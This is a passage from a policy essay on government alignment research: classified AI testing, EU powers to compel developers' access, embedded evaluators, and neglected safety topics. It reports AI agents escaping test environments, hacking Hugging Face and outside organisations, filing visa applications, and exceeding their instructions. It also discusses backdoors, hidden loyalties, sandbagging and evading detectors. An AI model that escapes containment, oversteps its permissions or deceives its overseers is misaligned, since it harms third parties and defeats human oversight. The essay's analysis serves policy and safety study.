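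CAISI, now CAISSI, is responsible for part of this work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's tasks the search for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. The main findings in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) cover the Chinese open model's capabilities and its resistance to misuse and hijacking, but not backdoors. The centre may have found none, may not have looked for them, or may have chosen not to publish the result.

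A model could also be loyal to the government doing the searching, and a secret programme could do little to reassure the public about that.

### Spies, and models on classified networks

Intelligence services have long experience of employees who deceive them for years. Research on AI control similarly assumes that models may be deceptive, so the services' files on such employees might help.

Much of that experience is already public. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has collected cases of insider crime and published advice on preventing it for about two decades, and court records and official inquiries describe the famous spies in detail. The secret files would add unpublished cases and investigators' methods. But the comparison between spies and models is loose. Investigators examine a suspect's money, travel and friends, and a model has none of these. Unlike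 with a spy, researchers can copy a model, put it in the same situation a thousand times and inspect its internals. A retired counterintelligence officer could probably pass on the general lessons, such as limiting what any one person can reach, without revealing a case. So it is doubtful that the secrets are relevant here or that the research would need to keep them.

Models that work on classified networks are a better case. In June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the memorandum. The second requirement is close to a definition of alignment, and someone has to check whether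 the models meet it.

Published studies of the same models in ordinary offices would answer much of the question, but probably not all of it. Intelligence work involves documents, tools and chains of command that may be absent from a model's training, and these may expose hidden flaws. Outside researchers cannot see the records of what the models did because the work is secret, but an agency could still share its findings. For example, it could tell a developer in what percentage of long tasks its model exceeded its instructions, without describing any of the tasks.

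All four premises hold fairly well for this research because the government's own use of AI creates the secret. But the research might be modest, closer to monitoring a product than to inventing a remedy. Its value would depend on how often the models behave differently on those networks, which outsiders cannot estimate.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The main American programme of secret AI testing focuses on cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, rather than on alignment. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads civilian cyber defence, 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.

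Officials also had to set a threshold for what counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting other officials. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". NIST has only a consulting role, through the commerce secretary.

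White House officials announced in early August that they had completed the voluntary framework. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Officials would not publish the framework itself, though it is not classified and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

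A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government released 132 pages of records. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who saw them, thought they revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Officials later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

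None of this is alignment research, because the NSA's staff measure what a model can do to a computer system, and a perfectly obedient model could score as highly as a treacherous one. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift away from AI safety, such as building human values into models, and towards protecting AI and infrastructure from attack.

The framework also leaves out open models, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out, and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. It therefore excludes the leading Chinese models, about which American intelligence services are most likely to know something that outsiders do not. If the argument from secret knowledge is sound, a secret programme should start with those models.

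### What CAISI may publish

CAISI's evaluations are unclassified, but on 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the order. The Journal linked the decision to fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials in the Journal's account, and adds that CAISI would keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

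Publication continued at first. On 17 July NIST released the assessment of GLM-5.2, which CAISI had finished nine days earlier. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the British institute, followed on 23 July and found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best recent models at cyber tasks. Both models are Chinese, so perhaps the pause covered only American ones, or perhaps officials made exceptions.

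By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Its story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), says that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. But the centre still publishes guidance on methods. On 24 November it invited comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on how to measure the extra help that people get from AI. ("SI" is the administration's term for AI.)

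It is reasonably clear that officials restricted CAISI's reports on particular models, but the instruction does not appear in any public official document, and its exact scope is uncertain. Delays before publication are not new either. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that the centre tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, only for the results to "languish internally".

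Anyone with the skill and the computers can test an open model such as GLM-5.2, so the government would not gain an exclusive capability by withholding CAISI's results. If officials suppress an unclassified evaluation, the public benefits less from the work and outsiders may have to repeat it. Claims about what only states can do should rest on secrets that a state needs to keep, since governments often withhold information for other reasons.

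### Checking and building on secret work

Some secrecy has a sound purpose. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy helps alignment research in the same way, because anyone who plants a hidden loyalty in a model would like to know which detectors they need to evade. Published tests can also end up in training data, and a model that has learned about a test may recognise it. But a nonprofit can keep its test questions private too, and doing so seldom requires a security clearance.

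Hickok objects that secrecy shuts out the people who might notice a mistake. Academics, journalists and smaller companies cannot find out what the threshold is, how officials chose it, or whether they apply it consistently. Developers' own staff may not know either if they lack clearance. She contrasts this with medicines and cars, where regulators publish their criteria and keep records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine.

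Classification probably harms alignment research more than capability testing. If the NSA's benchmark shows that a model can break into a network, the agency can act on that without explaining it to the public. A detector for hidden loyalties is of little use until developers adopt it, and they will want to know when it fails. Researchers improve such methods by breaking them, as AISI's staff did with control measures. At most a few dozen people would test a classified method this way, and outsiders who did not know it existed might spend a year reinventing it.

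In terms of the formula, secrecy can lower V, the value of the project, at the same time as it makes p, the chance that others would do the work, close to zero. Suppose a detection method would be worth 100 if every developer could use it, but only 25 if it had to stay with one agency. With displaced work worth 30, the secret version would lose 5, even if nobody else could have produced it. (These are invented numbers again.)

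Mingyan Liu proposed a partial remedy in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* on 9 October 2026. She objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. She wants the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres are outside the civil service, often run by universities or nonprofits, and work for the government under long-term agreements. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

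The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and working relationships with the agencies. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Liu accepts that another layer of assessment would take time and money, but thinks the existing contracts make the cost manageable. Cleared federal agencies would still take the final decision. She also proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who receive early access to models.

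Her proposal would help catch errors, which is a major reason for independent checking in general. It would do less to help other researchers build on the work, because the assessors could not tell them what they had learned. The centres also depend on government money, though not on the developers'. An assessor whose main customer is the Department of Defense may hesitate to tell the department's intelligence agency that its benchmark is poor.

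Alignment research could borrow a different arrangement from TrojAI. Outside researchers would write detectors and publish how they work, and cleared staff would run them on the secret examples and release only the scores. Outsiders could then improve the methods without anyone revealing which models were in the collection or how the government got them. The scores might still reveal a little, and researchers learn slowly if they cannot see why a detector failed. Even so, the government would need only a small team to guard and run the test, and others could do most of the research.

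Liu's proposal also affects what "only states" can mean. The engineers at Lincoln Laboratory work for a university, and contractors run most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, including the ones that hold nuclear secrets. These people already do classified research, so a state can benefit from its secrets without employing the researchers itself, but only the state can decide who sees them. A government that wanted secret alignment research could clear a university group or a developer's own safety team. That would raise p, which was low only because the government had kept those people out. Before AISI did such a study itself, it would have to compare its cleared staff with the best outside team ministers would clear, so the choice is a matter of comparative advantage.

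## Studies that need a legal power to compel access

A government can choose who sees its own secrets, but most of what alignment researchers lack belongs to developers. This includes models not yet on sale, logs of what AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision) did inside the company, and records of how the company trained a model. A developer can refuse to show these to a university, a nonprofit or the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and only a state can make access a legal requirement.

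The argument for government research based on compelled access has three premises. The study must need something that a developer would refuse to provide, or would provide only on terms that spoil the result. A law must be able to compel the developer to provide it. The law must also let officials use what they obtain for research, and a power meant for enforcing rules may cover only what is relevant to a possible breach.

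### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, two powers over developers of general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Article 92 lets the AI Office examine the model itself.

Article 91 is mostly about compliance, but one clause comes closer to research. It lets the Act's scientific panel of independent experts ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its own work, which includes helping to develop ways of evaluating what models can do. The panel's members took up their posts only in June 2026, so it is too early to know how broadly the clause will apply.

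The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to conduct an evaluation for either of two purposes. The first is to assess whether a developer is complying, if the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough. The second is to investigate "systemic risks at Union level", roughly the risk that one of the most advanced models causes large-scale harm in the EU. The Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives, but it does not have to suspect a breach to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among those risks, so a study of whether a model deceives its developer could plausibly qualify.

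The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed rules, lets officials request access to everything that the developer's own employees can reach. This includes source code, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour) and the machines that run the model. Officials can set a minimum connection speed so that the developer cannot comply with a connection too slow for testing. They can also make the developer switch off its logging, which matters for alignment research because a developer that recorded the test questions might train its next model on them, deliberately or not.

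A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Article 78 imposes strict confidentiality duties on officials and any outside experts the Commission appoints. They must protect trade secrets, ask only for data they strictly need, and delete the data once it has served the purpose for which they obtained it. Deletion would be the most awkward duty for researchers, since anyone comparing models over five years has to keep the early records. Officials could probably publish a conclusion, such as how often a model lied in tests, without revealing a trade secret, but a developer could argue that the conclusion itself reveals one.

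The AI Office has held these powers since 2 August 2026. It first used Article 91 on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and asked additional questions of developers whose models pose systemic risks. Further requests followed a series of escapes. In July an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The scientific panel then helped to write the formal questions. These required the companies to describe every case in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had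 changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The Commission has used its power to ask questions, but by early December there was no public sign that it had used its power to examine a model.

It is also uncertain whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this doubt, and no court has settled it. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' testing. There are reasonable arguments that the Act still applies. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that has broken into another company's network is arguably in the real world. Also, according to one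 of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that courts use to interpret it, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

Staffing also limits this research. The European Commission's AI Office has 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and those 40 have rules to enforce. The Commission could order a developer to open its systems and still have few people free to do alignment research on them.

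### Britain and the United States rely on agreement

AISI has more researchers but no legal power to compel access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that giving it one would take legislation. In a letter to the minister for AI on 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face break-in or whether the government was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

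American testing also relies on agreements, which Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government access to major models before and after release, but did not provide for telling the public about the tests. The review under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary. The Service says it could leave gaps if a developer declines to take part, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find a problem.

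In October, after Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had filed visa applications through the department's public website, the president's new AI task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the directive a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over developers. The task force called compliance a national security obligation but named no penalty for ignoring the directive, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. A duty to report gives researchers much less than a right to inspect models would, because the company still decides which incidents to acknowledge.

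Several proposals in Washington would change the law. The Congressional Research Service mentions H.R. 6356, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which mainly concerns discrimination but would require evaluations of some AI systems before deployment, and a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which outlines security testing of the most advanced models. The bill closest to a research power is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would make developers take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Both this bill and H.R. 6356 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal,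 not yet a bill, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

### The models withheld from AISI

At the start of September 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says that by 9 September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from the institute. The model was presumably Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had made available only to certain American organisations. Kelly reports that on 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

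Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners saw the models. One of them told Politico that this had been the policy with every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

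On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and developers could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times carried the news in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic was already withholding a model by 9 September, so AISI may have gone without access for more than a month.

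The companies may have had no objection to AISI. A research plan that depends on a developer's consent also needs the consent of the developer's government, which may have concerns unrelated to the research.

Seventeen days is a long interruption for tests that have to fit between the day a company finishes a model and the day it releases it, though it would be short for most kinds of science. Suppose AISI gave every new model the same sandbagging test for two years, to find out whether the behaviour was becoming more common. It could still test Opus 5.5 after its release, but the public version comes with safeguards that a company can switch off for an invited tester, so the result might not be comparable with the others. The gaps also wouldn't be random, because the White House was most concerned about the newest and most capable models, from which AISI would learn the most about the trend.

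If Parliament had required the companies to share their models while the White House asked them not to, they would probably have sided with the US government, which had blocked Anthropic earlier that year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The EU could face the same conflict, although the threat of losing access to its larger market would give it more leverage. A power to compel access is most reliable in the developer's home country. For most of the leading models, that is the United States, where Congress has not created such a power.

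Cavanaugh and Camilleri would instead like AISI to put more effort into research that does not need early access, such as ways of identifying agents and tracing what they do. That would be prudent, but the studies that do need access would remain undone. Three study designs show how much difference a legal power to compel access would make.

### One test for every developer's unreleased models

Suppose researchers want to know which leading developer's models are most likely to deceive people. They write one protocol that sets the tasks, tools, number of attempts and grading rules, and run it on each developer's newest model before release.

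AISI and several nonprofits already test models from more than one developer with permission, but relying on permission can distort the comparison. If five developers' models deceived people in 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9 percent of trials, the average would be 3 percent. If the developer of the worst model declined to take part, the average would fall to 1.5 percent, making the industry's models look half as deceptive as they are. Developers that agree can also set different terms. If one lets researchers read its model's reasoning and another shows only the final answers, the researchers will catch more of the first model's lies, and the more open company will look worse.

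Article 92 could deal with both problems, because the Commission can demand the same access from everyone. But the Act requires a separate request for each model, stating its purpose and reasons. It is also less certain that the power covers unreleased models. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but lawyers who rely on the research exemption would presumably disagree. The Commission would have a stronger legal case if it tested each model on the day it went on sale. That would preserve the comparison, but officials would discover that a model was dangerous only after the public had it.

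A legal power to compel access helps this study mainly by including developers that would otherwise refuse. If every developer would accept the same terms, a nonprofit could run the protocol just as well.

### How often agents misbehave inside the companies

Developers are among the heaviest users of their own agents, often in versions that nobody outside the company has seen. A researcher might ask how often these agents do something nobody told them to do, such as bypassing an access control, and whether this happens more at some companies than at others.

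Published incident counts alone don't show which company has the higher incident rate. Suppose company A reports 6 incidents and company B reports 2, but A's agents worked for 2 million hours and B's for only 100,000. B's rate is then 20 incidents per million agent-hours, compared with 3 for A.

Even the rates can mislead, because a company can count only what its monitors catch. The table continues the invented example.

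| Company | Incidents found | Agent-hours | Found per million hours | Share of incidents caught | True rate per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2,000,000 | 3 | 10 percent | 30 |
| B | 2 | 100,000 | 20 | 100 percent | 20 |

A looks worse on the raw count, better on the rate, and worse again once the rate is adjusted for the incidents its monitors miss. The numbers are also small. If the two companies' agents misbehaved equally often and their monitors were equally good, B would still have 2 or more of the 8 incidents about one time in twenty.

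By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). It does not appear to have published any measure of total use with them, and without one outsiders can't calculate how often its agents misbehave. If the agents had worked for one million hours, the rate would be 100 times higher than if they had worked for 100 million. The cluster in May and June is also hard to explain. The models of that time may have been worse, or OpenAI may have looked harder at those months.

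OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the cases. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that publishes 19 cases looks worse than one that publishes none.

The companies would also have to agree on what to count. Anthropic's model submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May. Those could count as one incident, two, or twenty. A company choosing its own definition would be tempted to pick the one that gives the smallest number.

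A proper study would therefore need a single definition of an incident for all developers, the total hours of work, and an estimate of how many incidents the monitors miss. Reading a random sample of logs would be slow. If incidents happened 20 times in every million hours, a reviewer would have to read logs covering about 150,000 hours of work to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Researchers would instead have to run their own monitor over the full logs, on the developer's computers, and check by hand whatever it flagged.

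No developer has an obvious reason to agree to the study. The logs describe unreleased products, and the results would rank developers against their rivals. A company that expected to come last would refuse, and the others might then reconsider volunteering.

The European Commission could get at least some of the numbers. Its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic already cover every breach of containment, which is close to a count of one type of incident. The published summary does not mention hours of use, but the Commission could ask for them on the ground that assessing a risk requires knowing how often incidents happen. A complete set of logs would be harder to justify as "strictly necessary", and a developer might again object that the Act does not cover its internal testing. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents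 and to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, but it gives nobody a right to inspect the logs.

The case for a legal power is still strongest for this study, because comparing the companies' rates requires all of them to take part at once, on the same terms, and agreements have so far not produced that. Without such a power, each company could still measure its own rate, and an invited nonprofit could check it.

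### Tracing an incident back to training

When an agent breaks into another company's network, its developer can close the gap the agent used. An alignment researcher also wants to know what in the agent's training made it willing to try. AISI has replayed an incident of its own from July 2026, but a replay shows only what the finished model does.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Researchers could put each checkpoint into the situation that led to the incident, find the stage at which the model began to misbehave, and look at what it was learning shortly before. Perhaps the training included programming tasks on which the model earned a reward for finishing, even if it had ignored a restriction to do so. To test this, they would take a checkpoint from before the misbehaviour began, train it again without those tasks, and see whether the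 misbehaviour still appeared.

A developer would have good reasons to refuse. Its training methods are among its most valuable secrets, and if outsiders showed that the company had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, the victims could use the finding in court.

The Commission could probably obtain many of the records under Article 91 if it showed that it needed them to judge compliance. The rules for Article 92 mention weights and source code but not training data or checkpoints. That list is not exhaustive, however, and some of a developer's employees surely have access to the data and checkpoints. But nothing in the rules clearly obliges a developer to retrain a model for a regulator, and without retraining, researchers would have a plausible explanation that they could not test.

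The US National Transportation Safety Board has faced a similar problem in investigating air accidents. It can demand an airline's records, and its job is to prevent future accidents. Federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages, and manufacturers lend it the engineers who know the aircraft best. The AI Office both investigates companies and fines them, which gives a developer's lawyers a strong reason to answer its questions as narrowly as they can. A power designed for research would need something like the aviation arrangement, so that companies can help find the cause of a failure without giving evidence to the people suing them.

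### What developers have granted by contract

In the autumn of 2026 two developers agreed to a great deal, which weakens the argument so far because it depends on developers refusing.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the six to the examiners who work inside large banks. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

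Unlike AISI's researchers, an embedded assessor with an employee's access might be able to read the training records and ask the engineer who wrote them what they mean. This could be more useful for tracing an incident than documents that a company's lawyers had assembled for a regulator.

Such agreements raise both p and q in the formula. If there were a 90 percent chance that METR would trace an incident at Anthropic, and its study would deliver 90 percent of the value of a government one, pq would be 0.81, above the switching value of 0.7 in the earlier examples. A state that compelled Anthropic to accept a second team to do the same work could therefore easily waste its own researchers' time.

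METR's position is weaker than a bank examiner's, however, because bank examiners are public officials whom a bank cannot refuse, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic also decides how much access each evaluator gets and how freely it can publish, and it gives its other evaluators less of both.

The AI Office evidently considers the terms unsettled. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. Its questions include whether evaluators should see training data and logs of internal use, and how to resolve a dispute about widening the scope of an assessment. Others concern the grounds on which a developer might redact or delay a report, and whether the report should disclose that a redaction affects its conclusions. The number of the three studies that an embedded team could finish would depend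 on the answers.

### What is left for the law

Researchers who rely on contracts can study only the models of developers that agree to sign. Developers with the most to hide are the least likely to sign, so a study of deceptive models that leaves them out may miss most of the deception it was designed to find. The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access and keep its model off the European market. No one else who wants to study an unwilling developer's private models has comparable leverage.

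The law may also have helped bring about the contracts. The EU's requests for information asked developers about external evaluation, among other subjects. OpenAI announced its four assessors about a month after Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described those requests in a speech. The timing is weak evidence, since the company was under pressure from many sources after its agents' escapes. But if developers invite assessors partly to avoid inspections, the legal power to send inspectors increases outside access even when nobody uses it.

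Rival companies are harder to compare by agreement. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it the obvious candidate to compare them. But to publish a table of their incident rates, it would have to use confidential figures from both, and either company could presumably ask it to redact its own. The table would also leave out any company that hadn't signed an agreement. A law could define an incident and set the measure of use for all of them, just as financial regulators tell banks how to calculate their capital.

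The remaining case is findings a company would rather not have. Developers don't always suppress these, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents that embarrassed them. But a contract's agreed scope can exclude awkward questions before anyone has asked them, and an assessor who hopes to be invited back may not press to include them. OpenAI's 19 cases, apparently published without any figure for total use, are a mild example of such an omission.

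The state has to compel access, but the researchers don't have to be civil servants. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to give data access to university researchers whom a national regulator has vetted. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, use the data only to study systemic risks and a few related matters, and publish their results free of charge. The Act's provision is the closest existing precedent for a law that compels access for research rather than enforcement, but the AI Act has no equivalent for AI models.

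Finding experts who are independent enough would be difficult. When the Commission chooses experts for an evaluation under Article 92, it must consider any contracts they have had with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude an expert, but METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all now have them. The people with the most experience of working inside developers would therefore be among the easiest for a developer to object to. University researchers often have grants or computing credits from the same companies. The state may end up employing some of its own researchers for this work because it is one of the few employers that do not need the developers' money or permission.

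## Public-interest questions that companies and universities neglect

A lot of alignment research doesn't require secret information or legal powers. Anyone with enough money, time and computers could do it, yet some of it doesn't get done. A government that takes on such work is relying on the claim that others will neglect it, which is hard to check because it depends on what they do next.

### Why useful research goes undone

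The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that companies do too little basic research because the results are often useful in a business they aren't in. In 1962 another economist, Kenneth Arrow, added that people can copy knowledge for far less than it costs to find. Knowledge is also hard to sell, because buyers can't tell what a discovery is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

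Suppose a developer could spend £5 million to find out why models deceive the people who check their work, and the answer would be worth £50 million to the industry and its users. If the developer published the answer, rivals would get it for free, and the developer's own share of the benefit might be £3 million. It would sensibly decide not to do the study, even though the benefit is ten times the cost. Keeping the answer secret might raise the developer's share, but then nobody else could use it.

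Much of the benefit of safety research comes from preventing accidents, and the people spared often have no dealings with the developer. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives this as one reason why developers may neglect large-scale risks. It also argues that competition pushes developers to spend on whatever gives them an edge, and that people can see a model becoming more useful much more easily than they can see it becoming less dangerous. The paper does not try to measure how much of the risk developers bear themselves, so its argument doesn't show how large any neglect would be.

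Companies have a strong reason to do some alignment research, since a chatbot that does what its developer intended is a better product. The standard method of training on people's comparisons made models both better at summarising text and more likely to refuse harmful requests. Guest and colleagues therefore advise public bodies to favour work that reduces large-scale risk the most relative to how much it improves usefulness.

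Suppose project A would reduce risk by 10 units and also improve the product, so there is a 90 percent chance that a company will do it anyway. Project B would reduce risk by only 6 units and wouldn't increase sales, so the chance that a company will do it is 10 percent. Leaving aside displaced work, a public body reduces expected risk by 1 unit if it chooses A and by 5.4 units if it chooses B.

The advice is harder to apply to real projects. Experts disagree about which work has the best ratio, and some of the paper's reviewers disputed its examples. A public body with a large budget may also use up the best opportunities and have to move on to work that companies find more attractive.

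Universities have different incentives. Academics need to publish, usually new results, and doctoral students need to do so within a few years. This suits work on interpreting a model's internals, for instance, which doesn't require the largest models and produces plenty of papers. It is less suited to training models from scratch, recruiting tens of thousands of participants, or checking somebody else's result. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot survey of alignment papers, none of which had been independently verified. A pilot can't establish a rate for the whole field, but the result is what one would expect if checking earns academics little credit.

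Universities may neglect the same questions as companies. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that academics tend to follow the industry, which has the computers and hires away much of the talent.

### What the publication counts show

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. The institute's researchers searched the companies' websites, as well as a preprint server for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three. They put each paper under the heading that fitted it best.

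| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training, including debate | 31 |
| Interpreting a model's internals | 19 |
| Reliable behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| New kinds of AI designed to be safe from the start | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models, built for experiments | 1 |
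| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 |

The researchers also considered whether each topic would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or improve its products. They expected research on deliberately misaligned models, interactions between systems, and new designs to stay neglected. A company that builds a deceptive model for an experiment, for example, may alarm the public and give future plaintiffs evidence that it knew of the danger.

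The researchers' forecast about misaligned models now looks doubtful, because Anthropic's 2025 experiment with a concealed objective, described above, was research of this kind. They had allowed, however, that Anthropic might continue such work despite the incentives. They were more accurate about control research, which they expected companies to take up if outsiders showed that it was promising. OpenAI and Anthropic have since taken it up.

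A topic that companies neglect may already have a generous government funder, in which case a second government funder would add less. Companies had published almost nothing on new designs, for example, but ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, had already put £59 million into one approach.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made a broader count that includes universities. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, they collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They classed 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, with help from a language model. They then searched titles and abstracts for terms linked to high-risk uses and effects, and credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.

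Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with these high-risk areas. Behavioural risks, which included persuasion, addictive features and flattery of the user, were the subject of 6 of the companies' 1,527 papers and 16 of the universities' 3,578. Both shares are about 0.4 percent, so the universities did little to fill the gap. But Strauss and colleagues also found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release. By their count, alignment as a whole is one of the less neglected subjects, and the gaps are mostly in research on what happens once a model is in use.

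Chalkidis and Søgaard got a similar result in the newest of these counts, which searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only 10 dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. None covered the loss of skills through reliance on AI, and two covered addiction. Chalkidis and Søgaard also found little on these threats in the companies' technical documents.

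All three counts depend on where the researchers looked and which words they searched for. A psychologist who studies dependence on chatbots may publish in psychology journals, which Chalkidis and Søgaard did not search. The think tank's count missed relevant Google DeepMind work on interacting systems because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keyword. The dataset that Strauss and colleagues used left out the final version of OpenAI's best-known alignment paper, which has about 13,000 citations.

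Paper counts also miss research that companies don't publish. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind, possibly because it wanted to keep results from competitors. A topic could therefore look more neglected even as work on it grew. In the formula above, unpublished work raises p, the chance that someone else does the study, but can leave q close to zero for everyone outside the company. Paper counts are thus less misleading than they first seem if the aim is to give other people knowledge they can use.

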